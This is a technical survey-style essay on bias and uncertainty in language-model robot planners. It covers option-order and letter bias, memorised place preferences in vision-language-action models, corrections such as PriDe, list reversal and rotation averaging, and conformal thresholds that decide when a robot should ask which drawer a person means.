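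More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote a long justification and then used an arbitrary rule anyway, such as choosing the first option in a shuffled list. If a planner reasoned this way about two drawers, its choice would depend on the order in which they were listed but would look like a considered default.

These scores measure how much models agree with each other, or people with each other, but not how much models agree with people. If every model chose the top drawer and every person meant the middle one, both groups would score perfectly. To find out whether a model's default is useful, a tester has to compare the model's choices with what people meant.

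Aharon and colleagues came closer to this in a second experiment, which used 65 real cases of missing hikers. They gave a model a map and asked it to predict where the hiker had been found. The best of four prompts that asked for a salient location reduced the average error by only 11 metres. In the 36 cases where the hiker had been near a salient feature, such as a trail junction, the average error fell from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. However, GPT-5.5 had selected those cases using maps that showed where the hiker was found, so a search team could not have identified them in advance. Similarly, a robot's default helps when the person meant the obvious drawer, but the instruction alone doesn't show whether they did.

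Neither experiment involved drawers or shelves. If the preference for central options also applied to furniture, it would favour the middle drawer of three, not the top one.

### Preferences left over from training scenes

Some robots are controlled by a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and directly produces the arm's movements instead of choosing from a list. The model can still have a place preference, because it may have learned where objects usually were in its training demonstrations.

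Many researchers test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks in which the test scenes are almost the same as the training scenes. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the scenes and found that models with success rates above 90% often failed completely. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot still reached for where it had been. When they moved objects by more than 0.2 of the simulator's units, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero. A newer model, π0.5, still worked when objects were moved by about 0.4 units. Replacing the instruction with random letters left the robot's movements nearly unchanged.

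In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models and examined two layout changes separately. Adding distracting objects hardly affected five of the models, but moving the target objects caused a large drop in performance. Removing the instruction made little difference to one model, OpenVLA-OFT, on one group of tasks. When the researchers named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object. They concluded that the models tend to ignore language.

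Later experiments suggest a more specific fault, that the robot often repeats behaviour from training even when the task has changed. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) labelled what π0.5 did in 381 trials with altered scenes or instructions. The robot repeated a familiar behaviour from training in 69% of trials. This was usually the behaviour for the original task, but in 15% of all trials it was the behaviour for another task, so the new wording had changed the robot's choice without producing the right one. The robot at least approximately followed the changed requirement in 27% of trials. Removing the instruction may have mattered so little in some LIBERO tasks because the layout of the scene already identified the task.

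Nine of these trials show a clear place preference. The researchers swapped two objects and then shifted the one that now stood in the target's usual place. Each time, the robot tracked the shifted object instead of the one named in the instruction. It could see where the object was and adjust its movement, but it had selected the object by its place.

Other models and tasks give mixed results. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a robot had to put a named fruit on a plate. After the researchers swapped that fruit with another object, the robot grasped the correct object in only 3 of 18 attempts. *InstructMove* (2026) reports that π0.5 could find a newly named object in an unchanged scene, but it also often grasped something when the instruction gave no valid target. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that models followed new instructions much better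 once the object from the training task was gone.

Testing a robot with a clear instruction shows whether it has a reasonable default or a memorised location. If someone asks for the middle drawer, a robot with a reasonable default opens it, but one relying on memory may still open the top drawer. If the demonstrations came from the home where the robot works, the memorised location may match what people mean until someone rearranges the kitchen.

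More demonstrations of the same kind did not solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues varied the amount of original training data from 25% to 100%, success with swapped objects stayed at least 34 points below success in familiar scenes. They then added demonstrations in which the same instruction required a different movement, and trained the model on each original together with its counterpart. Average success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. On a real robot arm, with the same number of demonstrations, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40.

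The added scenes also have to look different from the originals. In an early version, Chen and colleagues mirrored some scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success in ordinary scenes fell from 94% to 24%.

A model can score well on robustness overall and still rely on a memorised location. *StellaVLA* (2026) reports 85.1% on LIBERO-Plus, 10.1 points above its comparison model, but the gain was only 0.1 points when the layout changed. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% and still lists large rearrangements of the scene as an unsolved problem.

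These results also matter for language-model planners, which often rely on a model of this kind to carry out their choices. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen, a model called RT-1 used camera images directly to carry out most tasks, including opening the drawers. RT-1 could have opened the top drawer when the planner had chosen the middle one. The 86% success rate for physical actions does not show whether this caused any of the failures, so a tester should record the planner's choice and the opened drawer separately.

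### Whether to act or ask

Even a good default is sometimes wrong, and the robot has to decide whether avoiding the mistake is worth a question. Let *p* be the probability that the person means the preferred place, *W* the cost of a wrong action and *Q* the cost of a question. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *W* on average. Asking costs *Q*, assuming that the person answers correctly. The robot should therefore act if:

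(1 − *p*) × *W* < *Q*

If 80% of people mean the top drawer, acting without asking fails one request in five. That is acceptable if a wrong drawer costs less than five questions. Suppose that answering a question takes 10 seconds of a person's time:

| What goes in the drawer | Cost of a wrong drawer | Average cost of acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a can that is easy to find again | 30 seconds | 6 seconds | 10 seconds | act |
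| keys that someone needs in a hurry | 120 seconds | 24 seconds | 10 seconds | ask |

The value of *p* has to come from what people mean, because the model's own probability may be far too high. If opening the wrong drawer is ten times as bad as asking a question, and the model gives the top drawer a probability of 0.95, then acting seems half as bad as asking, on average, so the robot acts. But if only 80% of people mean the top drawer, acting is actually twice as bad as asking, and the robot should have asked even though the top drawer was the most likely choice.

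A small sample leaves *p* uncertain. If 40 of 50 recorded requests meant the top drawer, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. At 67%, the robot should act without asking if opening the wrong drawer causes less trouble than about three questions. At 89%, the limit rises to about nine. The robot can therefore safely act if a mistake causes as much trouble as two questions, and should ask if it causes as much as fifteen. Between three and nine, the tester needs more data.

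One of the two possible mistakes may also be worse than the other. Suppose the object is a pair of sharp scissors, a child lives in the home and only the middle drawer locks. Wrongly using the top drawer is as bad as asking 20 questions, and wrongly using the middle one is slightly less bad than asking one, say 0.9 questions. If 80% of people mean the top drawer, the average harm from choosing it is equal to 0.2 × 20 = 4 questions, compared with 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for the middle one. The best action is to use the middle drawer, even though the person probably meant the top one, but asking is only slightly worse.

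A metal bowl in the microwave and a can in the wrong drawer count equally toward KnowNo's failure rate, ε. Lowering ε to prevent the first mistake also makes the robot ask more questions about cans.

An average of 80% can also hide differences between people. Everyone might mean the top drawer four times out of five, or one person in five might always mean the middle one. In the second case, a robot that acts on the default fails the same people every time, as in the earlier 100-task example. For those people *p* is zero, so the robot should ask them, at least until it has learned their habits.

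## Correcting for list order and option letters

A tester has to remove the influence of list order and option letters from a planner's probabilities before judging whether its preferred drawer is a good guess. Some corrections add almost no computation to each decision, while others need several prompts per decision, lengthy reasoning or a retrained model.

### Shuffling and changes to the prompt

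Shuffling the options once per task, as KnowNo does, requires no extra model calls, but each decision still depends on a single order. In the earlier worked example, the model gave the top drawer 0.90 when it was listed first and 0.60 when it was listed second. With a threshold of 0.21, the robot acts if the shuffle puts the top drawer first, because the middle drawer gets only 0.10, and asks if the shuffle puts the top drawer second, because the middle drawer then gets 0.40.

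The robot's software should shuffle the options, because models place the correct answers unevenly when they write the options. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, asking models to spread correct answers roughly evenly across positions helped, especially with larger models and those trained to reason, but smaller models still struggled. That request also covered a batch of questions, while a planner writes one list per task and so has no batch to balance.

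Changing the option labels doesn't reliably reduce letter bias. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* tested several label styles on GPT-3.5. The model's letter bias on MMLU, measured by RStd, was originally 5.5 points. Using numbers reduced it to 3.8, but putting the letters in brackets raised it to 8.1. Telling the model that the options had been shuffled and to consider them without bias raised it to 6.1.

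Removing the option letters reduced the bias far more, but the paper advises against it because accuracy usually fell. Without letters, a robot would also have to go back to comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend on their length and wording. KnowNo uses letters to avoid this problem.

Another change that takes little extra computation is to add an "I don't know" option and then choose the most probable of the other options. Choi and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B on the ARC-Challenge science questions from 52.3% to 60.7%. It also halved the mismatch between the letters the model chose and the letters of the correct answers. KnowNo's lists already contain a similar option, "an option not listed here", so a robot planner may gain less from this change.

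### Dividing out a letter prior

PriDe, the correction proposed in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, estimates how strongly a model favours each letter and removes that preference from its probabilities. It has four steps:

1. Take a small sample of tasks, such as 5%, and run each one in every rotation of its options.
2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the rotations. Every option has carried every letter once, so the options' merits add the same amount to each letter's average.
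3. Convert the averages back into probabilities that sum to 1. This gives a letter prior for each task, and the mean over the sample is the prior for all other tasks.
4. Run each remaining task in one order, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and rescale the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the prior is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the model gives 0.75 to the top drawer, labelled A, and 0.25 to the middle drawer, labelled B. Dividing gives 0.75/0.6 = 1.25 and 0.25/0.4 = 0.625. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.67 for the top drawer and 0.33 for the middle drawer.

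If the same prior applies when the drawers swap places, the model gives 0.43 to the middle drawer, now A, and 0.57 to the top drawer, now B. Dividing by the prior and rescaling again gives the top drawer 0.67. These two orders are also enough to recover the prior. The geometric mean (the square root of the product) of A's two probabilities, 0.75 and 0.43, is 0.57. For B it is 0.38. Rescaling the two means to sum to 1 gives 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

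PriDe doesn't need correct answers, so it can be used with ambiguous instructions. If the letters always run from A at the top, the prior also includes any preference for a list position, so dividing by the prior corrects for both letter and position preferences. Across 20 models, the prior was stable whether the researchers estimated it from 2% or 20% of the questions. A prior estimated on one subject also worked reasonably well on others, though accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different, so the researchers recommend estimating it again when the kind of task changes.

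PriDe's main weakness is that it uses one prior for every task. Suppose two drawers are equally attractive to the model, but it gives option A a probability of 0.8 in one kitchen and 0.4 in another. The average prior for A is 0.6. Dividing each option's probability by its prior and renormalizing improves the first result from 0.80 to 0.73, but moves the second from 0.40 to 0.31, further from an even split.

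KnowNo may have had this problem with GPT-3.5, whose letter preference varied with the context. Ren and colleagues write in the notes to their code that, because of this variation, adjusting the bias for certain options in the request to the model didn't help significantly. They give no figures and don't mention PriDe. But dividing by an average prior is also a fixed adjustment per letter, so it would have the same weakness. A tester can check for this by estimating the prior separately for different rooms and types of instruction. If the estimates differ widely, a single prior is unsuitable.

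Correcting with a wrong prior can also make results worse. When Ok and colleagues deliberately assigned the estimated prior values to the wrong letters, positional skew rose by about a third and accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points.

### Combining a list with its reverse

Running each task twice, once with the options in their original order and once in reverse, avoids having to estimate a prior. The letters stay in their usual order, so in a list of five the option at A moves to E, the one at B moves to D, and the one at C stays put. Wei and colleagues proposed multiplying each option's probabilities from the two runs and choosing the option with the largest product.

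In the worked example, the top drawer's probabilities of 0.90 and 0.60 multiply to 0.54, and the middle drawer's probabilities of 0.10 and 0.40 multiply to 0.04. Rescaling these products to sum to 1 gives the top drawer a probability of 0.54/0.58 = 0.93.

The alternative is to take the square root of each product before rescaling, which gives the geometric mean. The square roots are 0.735 and 0.200, so the top drawer's probability is 0.735/0.935 = 0.79, the same as the crossed test gave without any influence from order.

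Both versions choose the top drawer, but the product is too confident because it counts the model's belief about the drawers twice. If the model gave the top drawer 0.60 in both orders, there would be no order effect to correct, yet the product would raise the probability to 0.69, while the geometric mean would leave it at 0.60.

This matters when a robot uses a threshold to decide whether to ask. With a threshold of 0.21, the robot asks if the geometric mean is used, because the middle drawer's probability is 0.214, whereas the product lowers it to 0.07 and the robot acts without asking. The exaggeration also grows with the number of orders. Using the product to combine five orders that each support a probability of 0.79 would give more than 0.998, and a threshold set for two orders would no longer make sense.

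Setting a new threshold for the products would solve the problem if there were only two options, because the product and the geometric mean would then rank every task's probabilities in the same way and so give the same prediction sets. With five options, the sets can differ, so a new threshold would solve only part of the problem. Either way, the geometric mean is easier to use, because its scale doesn't depend on the number of orders and its values are less likely to round to 0 or 1.

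Reversing the list cancels only some preferences. If a model's preference rises steadily from A to E, an option that gains in one order loses the same amount in the other. But if the model favours both ends over the middle, an option at A moves to E and gains in both orders. Reversal also doesn't correct a preference for the third of five options, because that option stays in place.

Ok and colleagues confirmed this by adding artificial letter preferences to the models' scores on MMLU questions. A preference that ran from front to back didn't change any of the combined answers, but almost all of a preference for the outer letters remained. On four-option questions, about half of the unevenness in the models' own preferences remained after reversal, on average.

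Reversing the option list in KnowNo's soda task could have misled a tester. The top-drawer options were at A and E, so reversal would have swapped them and left both at the ends. A model that favoured the ends would still have seemed to prefer top drawers. Rotation would have moved those options into the middle.

For a list of two drawers, reversing the order is the same as using a full set of rotations. Each drawer appears once in each position, so any order effect that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds cancels completely.

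### How PriDe and reversal compare

In October 2026, Ok and colleagues published a direct comparison of PriDe and the reversal product. They estimated PriDe's prior on 5% of the questions in each benchmark. The table shows the results on the remaining questions, for benchmarks with at least three options. The changes in flip rate and skew are geometric means, converted from the logarithms in the paper:

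| Correction | Change in flip rate | Change in skew | Accuracy gap between best and worst letters for the correct answer | Change in accuracy | Change in share of questions wrong in every rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 16.7 points | – | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 points | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
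| PriDe, then reversal | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe mainly reduced the skew, and reversal mainly reduced the flip rate. They had similar effects on the accuracy gap, so that measure alone would not have revealed the difference. Applying PriDe before reversal kept reversal's lower flip rate and reduced the skew further than either did alone.

PriDe left the flip rate almost unchanged because it corrects each order separately, without requiring the corrected answers to agree. About 3.5% of questions stopped flipping, but 2.7% started. If every question had exactly the same letter prior, PriDe would remove all the flips. The remaining flips are therefore consistent with preferences that vary between questions, although errors in the estimated prior could also contribute.

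Reversal made answers consistent more often than it made them correct. On about two in five of the questions where the answer stopped flipping, the model settled on a wrong option. In roughly nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen that option most often across the rotated and reversed lists.

A similar problem can occur with ambiguous instructions, even though nothing in the scene makes one option correct. A planner that chose the top drawer in four out of five list orders may choose it every time after the correction. Its flip rate would fall, but people who meant the middle drawer would get the wrong one more often.

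### Averaging over all the rotations

A full set of rotations takes one prompt per option, which means five for KnowNo. The tester averages each option's probabilities over the prompts. The robot can run the prompts in parallel, so it doesn't have to wait five times as long, but this step still takes about five times as much computing.

*Bits or permutations?* gives an example in which averaging over rotations recovers the correct answer. A heavily compressed version of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, was asked which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. It chose A in all four rotations, whichever option was there. The average still gave the correct answer, flashlights and extra batteries, a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the next option.

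They picked that question to illustrate the method, but the overall results were also good. With 1,200 questions per model and no compression, averaging four rotations produced these changes:

| Model | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, four rotations | Disagreement, one order | Disagreement, four rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 49.4% | 54.8% | 42% | 19% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.4% | 71.2% | 28% | 15% |

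The disagreement columns compare answers from the original list and its rotations with answers from the reversed list and its rotations. Some disagreement remains because rotation keeps most neighbouring options together, as in the crossed test. Averaging the rotations of both lists would remove this disagreement too, but would take ten prompts for five options.

Compression can make the correction more valuable, which matters for a robot that runs a small model on its own computer. Storing the weights of Qwen3-0.6B in 4 bits instead of 16 made its answers much more uneven across the letters, and averaging then raised accuracy by 12.6 points instead of 5.3. The compressed model often flipped on different questions from the original, so a tester should check the compressed version itself. At 6 bits, the models lost no accuracy and each prompt required reading only 39% as much weight data,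 so running two orders at 6 bits would require reading less than running one at 16 bits. These figures come from simulated compression, so the actual time saved could differ.

Averaging and PriDe can also work together. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) cites a method that divides out a letter prior and averages the log-probabilities over all rotations. The flip rate fell from 33% to 14% in one result and to 18% in another.

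Some recent models may have little order effect to correct on clear questions. When Ok and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the same MMLU questions twice in the same order, 1.7% of its answers changed, compared with 1.6% when the two orders differed. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 6.2% and 6.7%. Averaging several answers could still make these models more consistent, but repeating the same order might work almost as well as varying it. These results don't justify skipping the correction for ambiguous instructions, because a choice between two equally suitable drawers, for example, could produce a larger order effect.

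Some providers return only text, without probabilities. *GYROval* (2026) calls reordering the only workable correction in that case. This is slightly too strong, since the PriDe researchers estimated GPT-3.5's probabilities by sampling 100 answers per prompt. Running the list in several orders and taking the most common choice requires fewer calls, but votes carry less information than probabilities. With five orders, an option's share of the votes can take only six values, so any threshold on it is coarse.

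Another approach is to have the model score each option without seeing the others, as Hanna and Feng did with exam questions. This also takes one prompt per option, but list order can't affect the scores. However, "an option not listed here" makes no sense without a list, so KnowNo would need another way to detect that all its options were wrong.

### Letting the model reason first

Asking the model to reason before it chooses takes only one prompt, but the model may write hundreds of words first. On questions with right answers, reasoning often reduces order effects. When Choi and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to think step by step, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 52.3% to 66.2%. The mismatch between how often it chose each letter and how often that letter was correct (CKLD) fell from 0.494 to 0.050. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the mismatch fell from 0.095 to 0.025,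 but accuracy stayed the same.

How much step-by-step reasoning helps depends on the model and the choice. It barely changed GPT-3.5's letter bias in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. It strengthened the order effect in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio choices, which are closer than multiple-choice questions to a choice between two equally good drawers.

Reasoning also interferes with KnowNo's measure of confidence. Once the model has written that the can belongs in the top drawer, it will probably give that option's letter a probability close to 1, even if it could easily have argued for the middle drawer. To measure the model's uncertainty, the tester would have to sample the reasoning many times, with the options in several orders, and count the final choices.

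### Changing the model itself

A developer who can edit the model's weights can build a correction into the model. This takes work in advance but adds little or no computation to each decision.

Choi and colleagues call their method bias node pruning. They give the model questions with the options in different orders and record its internal activity when it answers correctly and when it doesn't. They use the average difference over 32 questions as an estimate of the bias. They then find the rows of the model's final layer that interact most strongly with this difference and set them to zero. Setting 32 rows to zero in Llama-3-8B raised its accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 52.3% to 56.7%. The same procedure barely changed Mistral-7B's accuracy, which went from 67.4% to 67.2%, and did not change its letter bias.

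Pruning requires knowing which answers are right, so a robot developer would have to use clear instructions to find the rows to prune. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* that pruning could also remove features the model needs for reasoning.

Another method retrains the model by reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward answers more likely. Each training question appears in five orders, the four rotations and one reversal, and the model answers each order several times. An answer earns one reward for being correct and another for matching the most common choice across all five orders. If two choices tie for most common, every answer receives a penalty for inconsistency.

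The training compares each answer's reward with the average over all five orders. The standard method averages only over answers to the same order. With that method, if a model always answered A, its answers within each order would be all correct or all incorrect, so their rewards would be identical and the model would have nothing to learn from. Comparing across orders shows that answering A is correct in some orders and incorrect in others.

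Zheng, Yuan and colleagues trained three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and report that their method substantially reduced selection bias while keeping overall performance high across seven benchmarks. But training may not remove order effects completely. *Rigel-Ladon* cites a different system, trained with shuffled options, that still changed 2.3% to 2.8% of its answers when only the order changed.

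The consistency reward would be risky for ambiguous instructions. If two drawers fit equally well and neither counts as correct, a model can earn the full reward by always choosing the top one. The training would then replace an order effect with a place preference. Buchanan and Foster's retrained model split its choices almost evenly between two identical portfolios, which suggests a better goal. The training could reward similar *probabilities* for the two drawers in every order, so that both can pass the threshold and the robot asks which drawer the user means.

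### What to recalibrate

Any correction that changes the probabilities invalidates the old threshold, so the tester has to run the labelled examples through the corrected planner, recalculate their scores and set a new threshold. The old labels still apply if the options haven't changed, but someone has to label the new lists if pruning or retraining has changed the model that writes the options.

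Recalibration can remove many needless questions. In the earlier example with clear instructions, a letter preference made the robot ask for help in half of its tasks. Taking the geometric mean of the scores from each list and its reverse gives the correct option a score of 0.80 every time. Recalibrating then raises the threshold from 0.44 to 0.80, and the robot no longer asks about any of these instructions.

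For PriDe, the tester should estimate the letter prior on tasks that are not among the calibration examples. If the tester uses the same examples for both the prior and the threshold, the correction may fit them slightly better than it fits new tasks, and the guarantee no longer strictly holds. The calibration examples also need the same treatment as new tasks. PriDe as published averages the rotations for the sample it uses to estimate the prior and divides out the prior for everything else, so the calibration set should not mix the two groups.

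A prior estimated with one prompt can be wrong for another. LLaMA-30B tended to avoid C when the prompt contained no worked examples but favoured it when it contained five. Replacing the worked examples in KnowNo's prompts therefore requires estimating the prior again before resetting the threshold, as does changing the model version or the number of options.

### Why a place preference remains

None of these corrections removes a place preference, because they are designed to preserve the model's content preferences. If a planner gives the top drawer 0.80 and the bottom drawer 0.12 in every order, averaging across orders produces the same two numbers. PriDe has no letter preference to divide out, and consistency training has no inconsistency to correct.

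Removing an order effect can make a place preference more harmful. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 for the planner that gives the top drawer a probability of 0.90 or 0.60, depending on the order. With ordinary shuffling, the middle drawer has a probability of 0.40 in half of the tasks, so the robot asks half of the people who mean that drawer. After the correction, the middle drawer has a probability of 0.21 in every task. Unless recalibration lowers the threshold to 0.21, the robot opens the top drawer for all of these people without asking.

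## Getting the robot to ask when the preferred place may be wrong

A planner that gives the top drawer 0.80 and the bottom drawer 0.12, whatever order they are listed in, needs a different fix. A tester can lower the threshold for the bottom drawer, have the model list the readings that fit the instruction before it picks one, or give the robot examples of where a particular person keeps things. The first two usually make the robot ask about drawers more often, while the examples can eventually make those questions unnecessary.

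### A separate threshold for each intended place

Standard conformal prediction pools all the labelled examples, so success on other tasks can offset failures on one drawer. Class-conditional conformal prediction prevents this by setting a separate threshold for each class of correct answer, here each place a person might mean. For a place *k* and an acceptable failure rate ε, the tester repeats the earlier calibration using only the *n* labelled examples in which the person meant *k*. The tester sorts the scores and takes the one at position (*n* + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up, as q̂ for *k*. The threshold for *k* is 1 − q̂.

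The robot doesn't have to know which drawer the person means. It compares the top-drawer option with the top drawer's threshold and the bottom-drawer option with the bottom drawer's. Options that involve neither drawer form another class with its own threshold. The guarantee then holds for every place separately:

P(the set contains the intended option, given that the person means place *k*) ≥ 1 − ε

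New requests for each place still have to resemble the labelled ones for that place.

Suppose the threshold is 0.60 for the top drawer and 0.08 for the bottom drawer. The top drawer's probability is 0.80 and the bottom drawer's is 0.12, so both now enter the set and the robot asks. In the earlier example of 100 tasks with 20 drawer requests, the robot asks 20 more questions and avoids ten wrong placements. This is worthwhile if one wrong placement is worse than asking two questions. If 80% of people meant the top drawer, the same 20 questions would prevent only four mistakes, or one for every five questions.

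Separate thresholds can also reduce needless questions about other things. A separate threshold for the other 80 tasks in the example can allow 12 failures instead of five, so it can be higher.

If the classes are defined only by the intended place, calibration can miss failures on ambiguous requests when most requests are clear. Suppose 90 of 100 labelled requests for the bottom drawer say "the bottom drawer", and the model gets them right with high confidence. The ten ambiguous ones fit within the 15% allowance, so the threshold stays high and the robot still ignores the bottom drawer when nobody names it. The tester should therefore calibrate separately on requests that name a drawer and requests that don't, which the robot can tell apart from the wording. The guarantee then covers each combination of wording and intended place.

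The method needs at least six examples per place for a target of 85%, or 19 for a target of 95%. With fewer, the position of q̂ is past the end of the sorted scores, and the only threshold that keeps the guarantee is zero, which puts that place in every set. Even six is too few in practice, because the true success rate can vary widely from one small calibration set to another. *Introspective Planning* describes this variation with a beta distribution. For the 85% target, about one calibration set in 20 would leave the true success rate for a place below 72% if it held 20 examples, or below 79% if it held 100.

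A random sample of 400 tasks from the earlier example would contain only about 40 requests from people who meant the bottom drawer. But each place's threshold depends only on examples where the person meant that place, so the tester can collect 100 for each place instead of sampling at random. A kitchen with 20 drawers and shelves would still need 2,000 examples. Grouping places that the model treats alike would reduce the number, but the guarantee would then hold only on average within each group.

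*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* keeps a single threshold and changes how the tester scores an ambiguous example. It counts every option that fits the instruction as correct, so nobody has to find out which one each person meant. It then bases the score on the least probable of these options, whereas KnowNo uses the most probable. If the tester marks both drawers as correct, KnowNo's rule gives a score of 0.20 and this rule gives 0.88. With 80 drawer requests among 400 examples, the threshold falls to 0.12 or lower, so both drawers pass it.

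This rule works only if ambiguous requests are common enough. If they make up less than about 15% of the examples, the robot can fail on all of them and still stay within the allowed failure rate. KnowNo's location tasks made up about 14%, so they could have fit just within that limit. Half of the 80 calibration instructions in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* were ambiguous, which is too many to fit within it. The rule also makes the robot ask when the person would accept either option, such as a Coke or a Pepsi.

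### Stating the ambiguity before choosing

*Introspective Planning* has the model reason about which options fit the instruction before it chooses, whereas thresholds leave the model's probabilities as they are. The researchers first built 400 worked examples. For each one, a person marked the valid options, and the model explained why they were valid. For each new instruction, the software adds the three most similar examples to the prompt. The model then writes its options, explains which ones fit, and either names the valid ones directly or gives letter probabilities for conformal prediction.

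The help rate alone can't show whether this works, because a good planner should ask often when instructions are ambiguous. The researchers therefore added several measures, including the *overask rate*, which is the share of clear tasks on which the robot asks, and the *overstep rate*, which is the share of its unassisted decisions that are wrong or overconfident. With GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen tasks, the results in percent were:

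| Method | Success rate | Help rate | Overask rate | Overstep rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 83.0 | 72.0 | 47.6 | 37.5 |
| model lists the valid options, without explanations | 90.0 | 65.5 | 11.1 | 26.1 |
| introspective planning with conformal prediction | 83.0 | 60.5 | 3.2 | 25.3 |
| introspective planning, valid options named directly | 99.5 | 68.5 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

The version with conformal prediction nearly eliminated needless questions but made almost as many bad decisions as KnowNo, overstepping on 20 tasks instead of 21. The overstepping rate fell because the robot acted without asking on 79 tasks instead of 56, and the increase came from clear tasks.

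Naming the valid options directly worked much better, possibly because a model that has just explained its choice puts most of the probability on one letter, so the probabilities no longer reflect the ambiguity mentioned in the explanation. However, the direct version comes with no guarantee and cost about twice as much to run as KnowNo. Its success rate also fell to 92% on new scenes and instructions.

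The researchers mention that biases from training data may tilt a planner towards certain options, but they didn't measure place preference. They made each of the two drawers the intended one equally often, but reported all the tasks together. The direct version's overall figure corresponds to one miss in 200 tasks. If the mix of tasks matched KnowNo's, about 29 of them would have left the location unclear, and a planner that always chose one of two places without asking would have missed about 14 of those. The direct version therefore can't have had a strong preference of this kind on these tasks. The version with conformal prediction missed 34 tasks, so it could have had one.

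A much simpler question also helps. Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, asked a model whether the instruction gave enough information to infer the intended object and location. They then combined the answer with two other estimates in a system called CURE. One is the plan's expected chance of success, *p*. The other, *F*, measures how unfamiliar the task is. To obtain it, they trained one neural network to imitate another on known tasks, and a large error on a new task indicates that the task is unlike them. With the weights they chose, the uncertainty is:

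*U* = 1 − (1 − 0.6 × *A*) × *p* + 30 × *F*

Here *A* is 1 for an ambiguous instruction and 0 for a clear one. For a familiar task (*F* = 0) with a plan that should succeed 95% of the time, the uncertainty is 0.05 if the instruction is clear and 0.62 if it is ambiguous. The formula has no term for how strongly the planner prefers one drawer, so a preference can hide the ambiguity only if it affects the judgment of whether the instruction is clear.

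Yin and colleagues scored each method by how success changed as the robot asked for help on more tasks. Methods that asked for help on the right tasks scored higher. On KnowNo's kitchen tasks, KnowNo scored 0.395 and the best version of CURE scored 0.547. Adding only the question about ambiguity to KnowNo raised its score to 0.501, which closed about 70% of the gap. CURE needs training data for each set of tasks, and its uncertainty values are not calibrated to real success rates. The main results don't distinguish between places.

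Introspective planning scored 0.005 in the same comparison, and its confidence had almost no correlation with success. Yin and colleagues suggest this may be because its initial success rate was high, and questions help little when the planner is already right. The result is also consistent with introspective planning performing worse when it relied on probabilities.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* includes the possible meanings of an instruction in its probability calculation. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, first lists what the person might mean and assigns each meaning a probability. It then estimates how probable each option is given each meaning. To get an option's final probability, the method multiplies each meaning's probability by the option's probability given that meaning, then adds the results.

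For example, suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "the drawer" meaning the top one and 0.4 to it meaning the bottom one, and that it picks the matching option 95% of the time for a given meaning. The top drawer gets 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, and the bottom drawer gets 0.41. Both would pass most thresholds. But if the model assigns the meanings 0.9 and 0.1, the results are 0.86 and 0.14, so the place preference is still present in the probabilities of the meanings. A tester should check those probabilities as well as the final ones.

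The researchers tested this on a robot arm that put a cup into a left or right bin, or a block into a left or right hole. The arm's control model proposed ten movements, a second model predicted their outcomes, and a third described the outcomes in words as options. Given 20 ambiguous instructions for the cup, an earlier system that never asked for clarification completed 10 tasks and took a wrong action on eight. The new system completed 13, took a wrong action on two, and correctly asked for physical help on the other five. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning did worse than listing the meanings, because the model often treated clear instructions as ambiguous and asked for clarification almost every time.

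Left and right bins are a good setting for measuring place preference, but the paper separates its results only into clear and ambiguous instructions. It does identify another way a place preference can arise. If all ten proposed movements put the block in the right hole, the left hole never appears among the options. When the researchers then asked the model to choose directly, it strongly favoured the right hole. Listing the meanings first moved some probability to "none of the above". A threshold can't help with a place that is missing from the list, so a tester should also record how often each place appears there.

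### Checking whether an action is possible

Other planners try to reduce needless questions by removing options that make no sense. *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment* (Mullen and Manocha, 2024) multiplies the probability of each option's letter by a feasibility score. One version of the score is 1 if the scene contains every object named in the option, and 0 otherwise. Another is the probability that a language model answers "True" when asked whether the action is possible and safe.

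In their kitchen test with GPT-4, at a success rate of 70%, the robot asked for help on 42% of tasks, compared with 63% for KnowNo. The robot had no arm, so it drove to the right object and a person lifted it into the basket. In *LBAP*, a later version of the paper, Mullen and Manocha (2024) again report a reduction of over a third in requests for help at that success rate.

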